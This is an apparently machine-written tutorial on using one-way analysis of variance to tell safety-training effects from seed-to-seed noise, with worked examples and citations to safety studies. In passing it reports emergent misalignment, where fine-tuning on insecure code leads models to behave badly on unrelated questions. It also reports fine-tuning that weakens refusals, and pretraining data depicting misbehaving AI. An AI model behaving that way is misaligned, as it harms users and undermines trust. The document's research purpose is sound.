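# Telling intervention effects from training-seed noise with a one-way analysis of variance

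## Why the same training recipe gives different safety scores

One-way analysis of variance tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. In research on language model safety, each group consists of models trained with the same recipe. Two models trained from the same starting point, on the same data and with the same settings, will usually get different scores on a safety test.

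This is a problem for a very common kind of experiment. Suppose a team trains one model with each of two methods for making models refuse harmful requests. In testing, the first model fulfils 21% of the harmful requests and the second fulfils 25%. These results don't establish that the first method works better, because with only one model per method, the team can't rule out that another training run of the first method would have come out at 26%, or another run of the second at 20%.

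### Interventions, runs, seeds and scores

An *intervention* is one way of training a model for safety. Most comparisons include an untreated control, which also counts as an intervention. Training starts from a *base model*, which a developer has pretrained on a large body of text. This training is often *fine-tuning*, which is shorter than pretraining and uses a smaller dataset. A *run* is one complete execution of the training and produces one trained model. A *score* is one run's result on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for grading the answers. A typical score is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfils, so lower is better.

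Several steps in training involve chance. To imitate it, a program generates a long sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number, the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, says the seed affects fine-tuning mainly through the order of the training examples and the starting values of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the seed sets the starting values of only the added weights. Even with every seed fixed, two runs can diverge because some computing routines are not exactly repeatable, as the literature review in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes.

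Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, showed that small random details of training can make a large difference to a model's performance. They added one new layer, with 0.0006% of the model's weights, to BERT, an early language model, and varied only that layer's starting values and the order of the training examples. On three of their four language tasks, they tried every combination of 25 sets of starting values and 25 orders, for 625 runs per task. Starting values and data order contributed about equally to the spread in performance. On those three tasks, some runs did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

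*Variance* and *standard deviation* measure the spread among runs. Suppose five runs of one intervention score 74, 76, 78, 80 and 82. Their average, or *mean*, is 78, and the runs lie 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points away from it. The squares of those distances are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which add up to 40. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 10. (Dividing by five would underestimate the variance on average, because the mean is calculated from the same five scores and so is closer to them than the true long-run average is.) Variance is in squared points, which are hard to picture, so researchers usually report its square root, the standard deviation. Here it is about 3.2 points, which is roughly the typical distance of a run from the mean.

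### How far apart the runs can land

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this spread for safety scores in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They wanted to study how harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, but first had to ask how to compare the safety of two models.

One study fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on each of two collections of everyday instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection had 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. The study trained each of the four combinations five times, with a different seed each time, and saved the model after each of five *epochs* (passes through the data). It tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories. A separate language model, which the benchmark's makers had fine-tuned on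 human judgements, judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. A model's harmfulness score is the share of requests it fulfilled. These recipes are the sort of ordinary customising that damages safety by accident, rather than safety interventions, but the question of how a new seed changes the score is the same.

Fraser and colleagues made two measurements that are easy to confuse. In one, they gave the benchmark five times to each base model and to a single fine-tuned version of it, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and at zero the model always takes the most likely next word. The scores differed from test to test, more so for the fine-tuned models, and Fraser and colleagues judged the differences large enough that a lucky or unlucky test could affect a researcher's interpretation. These differences are measurement noise,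 because each model stayed the same and only its answers changed.

The other measurement compared the five retrained models. At temperature zero, answering involves no randomness, so any difference in score comes from training. At temperature 0.7, randomness in both training and answering affects the score. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, where the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 harmful requests out of 440.

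The nine-point gap is the largest among forty combinations of model, dataset, epoch and temperature, so the typical gap was smaller. Fraser and colleagues do not state which temperature produced it, and if it was 0.7, part of the gap is measurement noise. They also report only the lowest and highest of each five scores, without standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of five are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, so the standard deviation for this combination is roughly 4 points. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by a little over 4 points on average, about as much as the two methods in the example at the start.

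Some of the findings held up well against this noise. In all four combinations, fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially above the base model's level, though by varying amounts. Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the same questions, again with five seeds, led to much lower harmfulness than using the original answers. The effect of temperature was less clear. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one model might have concluded otherwise.

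In an appendix, Fraser and colleagues repeat part of the work with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using the company's paid fine-tuning service. The fine-tuned models were safer on average than the base model, which they attribute to OpenAI's safeguards. Scores again varied widely across the five seeds. Fine-tuning one model cost $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, so they retrained only on Alpaca.

These "harmfulness" scores come from SORRY-Bench's judge, which records whether the model complied, and a compliant answer can be feeble or harmless. In a follow-up from the same group, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) graded fine-tuned models with both this judge and Llama Guard, a classifier of unsafe content. For the 1B Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth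 epochs, compliance rose overall while harmful content fell. The gap between 0.73 and 0.82 therefore shows a difference in compliance, which may or may not reflect a difference in harm.

There is also no standard amount of seed noise for researchers to look up and subtract. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, another early language model, with five seeds on each of thirteen language tasks. The standard deviation across seeds (they label it variance, but their formula takes the square root) was 0.07 points for spotting duplicate questions and 18.22 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A team therefore has to run its own recipes more than once to measure the noise in its comparison.

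### Conclusions that change with the seed

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) shows that the answer to a research question can depend on the seed. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned a range of open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds. Another model graded 720 answers from each trained model on a scale from 0 to 10. For each seed, they tested whether the gap in scores between the insecure-code and secure-code models was statistically significant, meaning that random variation in the answers alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

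Eleven models had results for both seeds. The insecure-code version was significantly worse with both seeds in two of them and with only one seed in three. One of those three was Llama-3.1-70B, where the gap was 0.99 points with one seed, just short of significance, and 2.06 with the other, far beyond it. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure-code version scored 0.33 points worse with one seed and 0.37 points better with the other, and only the second difference was significant. A team with only that seed might have reported that training on insecure code slightly improves the model's safety score.

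An example from outside safety is cleaner because the researchers repeated the experiment with new seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry whose errors seemed to fall steadily as the training set grew, by the equivalent of fourteen test items in a thousand. All of those models used seed 42. With three fresh seeds, the average errors at the four training-set sizes differed by at most one test item. One step of the original improvement had even been statistically significant across the test items.

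### Why one run is still the norm

Comparing two single runs directly assumes that the noise is zero, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges of its own earlier comparisons. The main reason for doing this is cost. *MetaDefense* (2025), a paper on a defence against harmful fine-tuning, explains in its publication checklist that the improvements were large, that experiments on language models are expensive, and that not repeating them is standard in the field. The documentation of released models rarely reports repeated runs either. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined the documentation of widely downloaded fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a public repository. In its sample of the most used models, 73% of the documents gave evaluation results, but only three documents (1.5%) gave results from more than one training run.

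Teams without enough compute to retrain a model often repeat a less demanding step instead. For *SHARD* (2026), a safety-training method, the researchers kept the trained model fixed and drew five fresh answers to each of 50 prompts. They state that this isolates the variation in answers and does not replace retraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset, and its error bars likewise reflect variation in the evaluation data, not the full variation between training runs. The word "seed" can also mislead, because some researchers use it for the number that controls a finished model's sampled answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) studies seeds in that sense. A reader who finds "five seeds" in a results table therefore has to check whether there were five trained models or one.

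A single training run per condition is sometimes enough, but not when the gap between conditions is only a few points. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, trained each condition once and reports no estimate of run-to-run variance. But its main finding was that the model's tutoring collapsed in 100% of cases under every training condition, which a lucky seed is unlikely to explain.

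### Measuring a difference against the runs

A difference between interventions is credible when it is large compared with the differences among repeated runs of the same intervention. If five runs of one method score between 20 and 22, and five runs of another score between 24 and 26, chance is an unlikely explanation for the four-point gap between their averages. If the runs instead range from 13 to 29 and from 17 to 33, the same gap is very weak evidence that the methods differ.

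*DACE* (2026) applies this reasoning informally. It compares a new safety-training method with an older one, MAGIC, using three runs of each on a single base model, and measures each difference in averages against the larger of the two standard deviations. The core safety differences were ten to a hundred times as large as the spread between seeds. Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, but these differences are large enough that a rough estimate is sufficient. The differences in instruction following and compliance with harmless requests were so small that the paper treats them as noise and does not rank the methods on them.

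Analysis of variance makes the comparison exact and extends it to any number of interventions at once. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who developed the method, introduced the term "variance" in 1918, first applied the method to crop data in 1921, and made it widely known with a textbook in 1925. In a 1923 study, Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie analysed the yields of plots with different crop varieties and fertilisers. Yields vary even between plots given the same fertiliser, so a difference can be attributed to a fertiliser only if the plots that received it differ from the rest by more than they differ from each other. In training, interventions correspond to fertilisers and runs to plots. To put both kinds of difference on one scale, Fisher used squared distances from a mean, which, unlike plain distances, add up exactly.

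## Splitting the variation into between-group and within-group parts

An invented example shows how the squared distances add up. A team compares two safety-training methods, interventions A and B, with a control that gets the same fine-tuning but no safety measure. It trains ten models in all and scores each by the percentage of harmful requests it fulfilled.

| Intervention | Scores of the runs (%) | Number of runs | Mean |
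| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 30, 34, 28, 33, 35 | 5 | 32 |
| A | 26, 30, 25 | 3 | 27 |
| B | 21, 25 | 2 | 23 |

The averages for the control and B differ by nine points. But the control's runs span seven points, and A's worst run did no better than the control's second best.

### A model of the scores

The analysis starts from a simple assumption about where each score comes from:

score = intervention mean + run deviation

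The score of run j of intervention i is xᵢⱼ = μᵢ + eᵢⱼ. If A is intervention 2 and its third run scored 25, then x₂₃ = 25. The intervention mean μᵢ is the average score the team would get by repeating intervention i indefinitely, and the run deviation eᵢⱼ is how far a run lands above or below that average. Fraser and colleagues got a harmfulness score of 0.73 from one seed of a recipe and 0.82 from another, so the two run deviations differed by 0.09. A run deviation also includes any measurement noise in that run's test, because the team sees only the test score.

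There are k interventions, with nᵢ runs of intervention i and N runs in total. Here k is 3, the nᵢ are 5, 3 and 2, and N is 10.

Some textbooks, like NIST's *The one-way ANOVA model and assumptions*, split the intervention mean into a common level plus an effect. This is the same model in different notation. NIST also distinguishes fixed effects, where the researcher chose the groups deliberately, from random effects, where the groups are a random sample from a larger population. A team that tests A and B to learn about those two interventions in particular has fixed effects.

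Nobody can observe μᵢ, so the team estimates it by mᵢ, the mean of the scores it has for group i. The three group means are 32, 27 and 23. The grand mean, m, is the mean of all ten scores.

### Why the squares add up

The distance from the grand mean to a run's score has two parts, one from the grand mean to the intervention mean and one from there to the score:

xᵢⱼ − m = (mᵢ − m) + (xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)

The grand mean is 28.7, so for the control's first run this is 1.3 = 3.3 + (−2). Squaring both sides produces an extra term, the cross term:

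(xᵢⱼ − m)² = (mᵢ − m)² + (xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)² + 2(mᵢ − m)(xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)

For the same run, 1.69 = 10.89 + 4 − 13.2. So the squares do not add up for a single run. They do add up over all the runs of an intervention, because the cross terms then cancel. The distance mᵢ − m is the same for every run of intervention i, so it comes outside the sum, and the cross terms total

2(mᵢ − m) × Σⱼ(xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)

The second factor is the sum of the scores' distances from their own mean, which is always zero. For the control, −2 + 2 − 4 + 1 + 3 = 0. This happens separately inside each intervention, so it makes no difference whether the interventions have equal numbers of runs. Chen (2024), in *Theoretical Proofs Related To ANOVA*, gives the same proof line by line. What remains is the identity on which the whole method rests:

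Σᵢ Σⱼ(xᵢⱼ − m)² = Σᵢ nᵢ(mᵢ − m)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ(xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)²

total sum of squares = between-group sum of squares + within-group sum of squares

The between-group part includes the factor nᵢ because it counts the squared distance (mᵢ − m)² once for each run of intervention i. The table shows all three quantities for the ten runs. The between-group and within-group column totals add up to the overall total, although the corresponding values in individual rows don't.

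| Run | Score | Squared distance from grand mean | Squared distance from intervention mean to grand mean | Squared distance from intervention mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control 1 | 30 | 1.69 | 10.89 | 4 |
| Control 2 | 34 | 28.09 | 10.89 | 4 |
| Control 3 | 28 | 0.49 | 10.89 | 16 |
| Control 4 | 33 | 18.49 | 10.89 | 1 |
| Control 5 | 35 | 39.69 | 10.89 | 9 |
| A 1 | 26 | 7.29 | 2.89 | 1 |
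| A 2 | 30 | 1.69 | 2.89 | 9 |
| A 3 | 25 | 13.69 | 2.89 | 4 |
| B 1 | 21 | 59.29 | 32.49 | 4 |
| B 2 | 25 | 13.69 | 32.49 | 4 |
| Sum | 287 | 184.1 | 128.1 | 56 |

Working with one intervention at a time is quicker by hand. The between-group sum is 5 × 3.3² + 3 × 1.7² + 2 × 5.7² = 54.45 + 8.67 + 64.98 = 128.1. The within-group sum is 34 (control) + 14 (A) + 8 (B) = 56.

The grand mean is the sum of all the scores divided by N, so an intervention with more runs has more influence on it: (5 × 32 + 3 × 27 + 2 × 23)/10 = 28.7. The plain average of the three intervention means is lower, about 27.3. It may seem fairer to measure from there, and the cross term would still vanish, since it vanishes for any central point. But for a central point c other than m, the sum of squares has an extra piece:

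Σᵢ nᵢ(mᵢ − c)² = Σᵢ nᵢ(mᵢ − m)² + N(m − c)²

With c at 27.3, the extra piece is about 18.7, which raises the between-group sum from 128.1 to 146.8. This increase comes only from the choice of central point, and measuring from the weighted mean removes it. The rest of the theory also relies on measuring from the weighted mean, as the expected values below show.

### Degrees of freedom and mean squares

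The two sums of squares, 128.1 and 56, cannot be compared directly because a sum of squares grows with the number of terms in it. If the team doubled the number of runs, the within-group sum would roughly double, even if the runs were no more scattered. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information in it, makes the two comparable.

The control's five distances from its mean must add up to zero, so if four of them are −2, 2, −4 and 1, the fifth must be 3. The control therefore contributes four degrees of freedom, A two and B one. The within-group total is seven, or N − k, the number of runs minus the number of means the team had to estimate.

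A similar constraint applies between groups. The intervention means deviate from the grand mean by 3.3, −1.7 and −5.7 points, and these deviations sum to zero when weighted by the number of runs in each group (16.5 − 5.1 − 11.4 = 0). Any two of them therefore determine the third, which leaves k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom. Adding the 7 within-group degrees of freedom gives the total, N − 1 = 9, so the degrees of freedom add up just as the sums of squares do.

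What counts as one observation here is one run, however many prompts the benchmark contains. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on models that screen for unsafe content, follows this rule. It trains its model three times at each of three sizes and averages each run's results into a single accuracy figure, so each of its significance tests has two degrees of freedom. (Those tests compare the three runs with the published score of a single older model, which they treat as fixed. They therefore leave out any luck in the older model's training.)

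Dividing gives the mean squares. The between-group mean square is 128.1/2 = 64.05, and the within-group mean square is 56/7 = 8.0. The F ratio is the first divided by the second, 64.05/8.0 = 8.01. Researchers usually set all this out in a standard table:

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between interventions | 128.1 | 2 | 64.05 | 8.01 | 0.016 |
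| Within interventions | 56.0 | 7 | 8.0 | | |
| Total | 184.1 | 9 | | | |

Penn State's *The Model* derives the same F ratio by comparing two ways to predict the scores. If the team predicts 28.7 for every run, the squared errors add up to 184.1. If it predicts 32 for the control runs, 27 for A and 23 for B, they add up to 56. The second prediction uses two more numbers, and the sum falls by an average of 64.05 for each. Extra numbers always let a prediction fit the noise a little better, and the within-group mean square estimates the improvement expected from noise alone, about 8 per number.

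### What the two mean squares estimate

Write σ² for the variance of the run deviations, and suppose for now that it is the same for every intervention. The within-group mean square estimates σ² whether or not the interventions differ. To see why, let aᵢ be the average run deviation among the runs of intervention i. Then mᵢ = μᵢ + aᵢ, and subtracting the intervention mean from a score removes μᵢ:

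xᵢⱼ − mᵢ = (μᵢ + eᵢⱼ) − (μᵢ + aᵢ) = eᵢⱼ − aᵢ

The within-group sum depends only on how far each run is from its group's mean. If B were more effective and its runs scored 1% and 5% instead of 21% and 25%, they would still be two points either side of their mean, and the within-group sum would still be 56.

The expected size of that sum follows from two facts: a single run deviation has variance σ², and the average of nᵢ independent ones has variance σ²/nᵢ. For one intervention,

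Σⱼ(eᵢⱼ − aᵢ)² = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ² − nᵢaᵢ²

On average the right-hand side is nᵢσ² − σ², or (nᵢ − 1)σ². Summing over the interventions gives (N − k)σ², and dividing by N − k gives σ². In the example, the separate variances are 8.5 for the control, 7 for A and 8 for B. Their average, weighted by degrees of freedom, is the within-group mean square of 8.0. The square root of this mean square, 2.8 points, estimates the standard deviation between runs of the same intervention.

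The between-group mean square contains the same noise plus any real differences. Let μ be the average of the true intervention means, weighted by numbers of runs, and let a be the average of all N run deviations. Then m = μ + a, and

mᵢ − m = (μᵢ − μ) + (aᵢ − a)

Squaring this, multiplying by nᵢ and adding up gives three terms:

Σᵢ nᵢ(μᵢ − μ)² + 2Σᵢ nᵢ(μᵢ − μ)(aᵢ − a) + Σᵢ nᵢ(aᵢ − a)²

The first term involves only the true means and is a fixed number. The middle one is zero on average, because run deviations are as likely to pull a mean up as down by the same amount, or at least balance out in the long run. The last equals Σᵢ nᵢaᵢ² − Na², a step that works only because m is the weighted mean. Each of the k pieces nᵢaᵢ² averages σ², and so does Na², which leaves (k − 1)σ². After division by k − 1,

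expected between-group mean square = σ² + Σᵢ nᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²/(k − 1)

Johns Hopkins' *One-Way Analysis of Variance*, a set of lecture notes, reaches both expected values by way of matrix algebra.

Suppose the true means were 30 for the control, 28 for A and 26 for B, and σ² was 8. Then μ would be 28.6, and the added term would be (5 × 1.4² + 3 × 0.6² + 2 × 2.6²)/2 = 12.2. The between-group mean square would average 20.2, about two and a half times the noise variance.

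If all the true means are equal, the added term is zero, so both mean squares estimate σ² and F should be near 1. With so few runs, however, F can vary widely. With 2 and 7 degrees of freedom and no real differences, half of all F ratios fall below 0.77, but their average is 1.4 because the within-group mean square is sometimes very small, which makes the ratio very large.

F can also fall well below 1. Fisher (1925) gives an example in which a laboratory divided a soil sample into four parts and grew bacteria from each part on seven plates. Because the parts came from the same soil, any differences between them should have come only from accidents of handling and counting. The mean square between parts was about half the mean square within them. Fisher concluded that this difference was well within the range of chance and that all 28 counts could be treated as one homogeneous set.

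F is computed from squared differences, so it doesn't show the direction of an effect. An intervention that made the model more harmful would raise F just as much as one that made the model safer by the same amount.

### From the F ratio to a p-value

To judge whether an F ratio of 8.01 is surprisingly large, the team needs to know how F ratios vary when the interventions have no effect. If the method's assumptions hold, these ratios follow the F distribution, whose shape depends only on the two degrees of freedom. The p-value is the area under its curve at or above the observed F.

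Software normally does this calculation, but with exactly three interventions there is a short formula:

p = (within-group sum of squares/total sum of squares)^((N − k)/2)

Here it gives (56/184.1)^3.5, or about 0.016. If the three interventions had the same true mean, an experiment of this design would produce an F of 8.01 or more about 16 times in a thousand. F must exceed 4.74 to be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

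With two interventions, this test is equivalent to the pooled-variance t-test, and F equals t². For example, comparing only the control and A gives t = 2.42 and F = 5.86.

### Which results need which assumptions

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any ten numbers in any three groups. The expected mean squares require the runs to be independent and to have the same variance in every intervention. Only the last step, from F to p, also requires the run deviations to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). One reason is that the F distribution describes the ratio of two independent estimates, and when the deviations are normal, the scatter within groups is independent of the group means.

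Independence is the most important assumption. It means that knowing one run's deviation doesn't help predict another's. If the team trained one model with B and tested it twice, the two scores would contain the same training noise. They would lie close together, making the within-group mean square too small and F too large. No calculation on the scores can reliably reveal this, so the team has to know how the runs were produced.

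Equal variance is a strong assumption in safety work, where a method may change how much scores vary between seeds as well as the average score. The variances in the invented example are similar, at 8.5, 7 and 8, but a variance estimated from two runs is nearly worthless.

A percentage is never exactly normally distributed, because it cannot go below 0 or above 100. When a method brings the mean score down to 1% or 2%, individual scores can fall much further above the mean than below it, so the distribution will probably be lopsided. The F test tolerates mild departures from normality fairly well. An occasional training run that fails altogether and lands 30 points from the rest is a greater danger. With ten runs, a team has little chance of checking the shape of the distribution from its own data, so it is good practice to state the normality assumption, as *RealGuard* does for its three-run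 tests.

### What the p-value means

The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on the misuse of p-values, *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar), describes a p-value as a measure of how incompatible the data are with a specified model. For an analysis of variance, that model assumes equal true means, independent runs, equal variances and normal deviations. A small p-value is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not necessarily the assumption of equal means.

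The 0.016 is also not the probability that the interventions are equally safe, which depends on how plausible an effect was beforehand. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 such experiments, only ten of them involve an intervention that works, and the test detects half of the real effects. At the 0.05 threshold, the laboratory will get about five significant results from those ten experiments and four or five from the other ninety. Nearly half of its significant findings are false, even though every test was done correctly.

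The p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. The same nine-point gap between the control and B would give a much smaller p-value with twenty runs of each, and a much larger one if the runs were more scattered. A large p-value is not evidence that the interventions are equivalent, because a test with two or three runs can easily miss a real difference. According to the ASA's statement, a p-value near 0.05 is by itself only weak evidence against equal means, and p-values become almost uninterpretable when researchers run several analyses and report only the significant ones. A team that scores its ten models on six safety benchmarks should therefore report all six results.

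A p-value of 0.016 is evidence that the three interventions' true means are not all equal, but establishing which of them differ takes further comparisons.

### Two published examples

*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) applies the method to repeated training runs in machinery fault diagnosis. It trains five neural-network designs on NASA engine data, with five seeds each and the same train-test split throughout. The analysis gives F = 8.63 on 4 and 20 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.0003).

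The split can be rebuilt from the published means and standard deviations. The five means are 75.8, 82.5, 83.4, 78.9 and 83.4, and the between-group sum of squares, which is five times the sum of their squared distances from the grand mean, is 224. The within-group sum depends on how the standard deviations were calculated. The usual method divides by one less than the number of runs, which would make the within-group sum 104 and F about 10.8. But the paper's individual scores for one of the designs show that it divided by five, the number of runs. On that basis, the within-group sum is 130 and F is 8.62, which matches the published value apart from rounding. The standard deviations range from 0.72 to 3.19, so the largest variance is about twenty times the smallest, and the equal-variance assumption looks doubtful.

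The paper also reports eta squared, a common measure of effect size equal to the between-group share of the total sum of squares. It is 0.633, which the paper describes as model choice accounting for about 63% of the variance in scores. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the between-group sum includes noise as well as real differences. Even when the true means are equal, the share averages (k − 1)/(N − 1), which is 17% for five designs with five seeds each. In the invented example, the share is 70%, and it would average 22% with no real effect.

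*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a similar split to examine the benchmarks instead of the methods. Sparse autoencoders break down a language model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The researchers trained four variants with three seeds each and saved nine snapshots of every run. For each of 34 benchmark scores, they divided the variance into parts between variants, between seeds and between snapshots of the same run. On two of the scores, the variant accounted for only 9% and 10% of the variance, so a comparison of single runs on either score would mostly reflect noise. Even these shares may be too high, because the average of three seeds still contains a third of the seed variance.

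### One run per intervention

If each intervention has only one run, N equals k, so there are no within-group degrees of freedom. Suppose the team had stopped after the first run of each intervention, with scores of 30, 26 and 21. Each score would be its intervention's mean, so every within-group distance would be zero. The within-group mean square would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the F ratio would be undefined too.

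The between-group mean square can still be computed, and it is 20.3. It estimates σ² plus the added term for real differences, but the data can't separate the two. The three scores are equally consistent with perfectly repeatable training where B lowers harmful compliance by nine points, and with no difference between the interventions and a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. That standard deviation is not far above the roughly 4 points implied by the most extreme of Fraser and colleagues' results.

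*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) is in this position. For each of two datasets, it trained one GPT-2 model, an early OpenAI design, on ordinary English, one on English with every sentence reversed, and one on English with negation placed according to the number of words in the sentence. The paper describes the outcomes as single-run observations that need replication before any statistical conclusion can be drawn.

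One additional run of any intervention would make the test possible, but with three interventions and four runs in total, there is only one within-group degree of freedom, and F has to exceed 199.5 to be significant at the 0.05 level. With two runs of each intervention, F has to exceed only 9.55.

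## Runs, prompts and repeated answers: which repetitions count

A team with only one training run per intervention still has hundreds of graded answers from each model. Treating those answers as the repetitions in the analysis usually makes the result look far more certain than it is, because the same training seed affects all of one model's answers.

### The experimental unit

An *experimental unit* is the smallest thing that can receive an intervention independently of the others. In a fertiliser trial it is the plot, and in safety training it is the run. Weighing fifty plants from one plot gives a precise estimate of that plot's yield but no information about how much plots vary. Prompts and answers from one run are likewise repeated measurements of that run.

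Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, coined the term *pseudoreplication* for testing a treatment's effect when the treatment was not repeated or the repetitions were not statistically independent. In an analysis of variance, this means dividing by the wrong mean square. Hurlbert checked 176 ecological experiments and found the error in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used a statistical test.

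Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, looked back on three common forms, which all have counterparts in model training:

- *Simple* pseudoreplication takes many measurements of one unit per treatment, such as 500 answers from the only model trained with each intervention.
- *Temporal* pseudoreplication measures one unit at several times, such as scoring a series of checkpoints from a single run.
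- *Sacrificial* pseudoreplication starts from a sound experiment with several units per treatment, but pools all their measurements and so sacrifices the information about how much the units differ.

In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a network once, records the delays of a million data packets and reports a tiny margin of error based on a sample of a million. But the student has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Krishnamachari usually recommends summarising each independent run by one number and analysing only those numbers, and a benchmark score is such a summary.

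The same error occurs when psychologists study language models as if they were people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants, because this makes the margins of error much too narrow.

### Five thousand answers from ten runs

Suppose the benchmark in the invented example has 500 prompts, and each of the ten models answers each prompt once. The judge records a 1 if the model fulfilled the request and a 0 otherwise. The control's first run scored 30%, so it has 150 ones and 350 zeros.

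The analysis by run gave F = 8.01 and p = 0.016. If the team instead enters all 5,000 zeros and ones as independent observations in three groups, it gets F = 15.7 on 2 and 4,997 degrees of freedom, and p is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. That p-value is about a hundred thousand times smaller, although the models and the averages are the same.

Splitting the variation into three levels shows where the extra precision comes from:

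| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between interventions | 6.405 | 2 | 3.203 |
| Between runs of the same intervention | 2.800 | 7 | 0.400 |
| Between answers of the same run | 1,013.950 | 4,990 | 0.203 |
| Total | 1,023.155 | 4,999 | |

The sums of squares for interventions and runs are the earlier 128.1 and 56, rescaled. Each squared distance now counts 500 times, once per answer, and is divided by 10,000 because the scores are proportions instead of percentages.

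Dividing the mean square for interventions by the mean square for runs gives 3.203/0.400 = 8.01, the same F as before. The pooled analysis instead merges runs and answers into one error term, (2.800 + 1,013.950)/4,997 = 0.2035, which gives F = 3.203/0.2035 = 15.7. Only 7 of that term's 4,997 degrees of freedom reflect how much runs differ, so the other 4,990 largely determine its value.

The smaller error term roughly doubles F. The inflated degrees of freedom are a separate problem, because the p-value is then calculated as if the team knew the size of the noise almost exactly. With 4,997 degrees of freedom, even the correct F of 8.01 would have a p-value of about 0.0003.

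A longer benchmark makes the error worse. With 5,000 prompts and the same ten scores, the pooled F would be 157, even though the team had trained no additional models. The F for the analysis by run would still be 8.01.

The pooled method can produce a "significant" difference between two runs of the same intervention. The control's third run scored 28% and its fifth scored 35%. Treating their answers as two independent samples of 500 gives p ≈ 0.017, though a small p-value is more likely here because these are the most extreme of five runs. The two models may well differ in how often they comply, but the team trained both with the same recipe, so the intervention can't explain the difference.

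Comparing answers is the right approach when the question is about particular models. For example, a company choosing which of two finished models to release does not need to know how a retrained version would behave. Even then, several answers to one prompt are not independent, because they share its topic and difficulty. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore groups every answer to a prompt, and to its paraphrases, into one unit. In one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold, which would have left the estimated effect unchanged but made its margin of error much too small.

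### What published experiments repeat

Pretraining is so expensive that researchers rarely repeat it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), each of which took about 20,000 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI chip. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents. AI systems behave badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's. Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action.

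The published error bars are standard errors over eight versions of the prompt, which combine four wordings with both orders of the two answers. A standard error is the typical distance of an estimate from the value it estimates. These bars show how sensitive each finished model is to wording and answer order, but they don't measure how much the result would change with a second pretraining run.

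The results can still be informative if the gaps are large enough. Two single runs of one recipe will differ by more than about 2.8 times the standard deviation between runs only one time in twenty, if run deviations follow a bell curve. Dividing each gap by 2.8 shows how noisy pretraining would have to be for the gap to be unremarkable:

| Training data | Misaligned choices | Gap from ordinary data | Standard deviation between runs that could explain it |
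| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | | |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | −36 points | 13 points |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | −14 points | 5 points |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | +6 points | 2 points |

For comparison, Fraser and colleagues' most variable fine-tuning recipe had a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. Pretraining runs may vary more, but 13 points would be extraordinary, so the benefit of the documents about well-behaved AI is very probably real. Tice and colleagues also got most of that benefit in separate runs that added the documents only in the last tenth of training.

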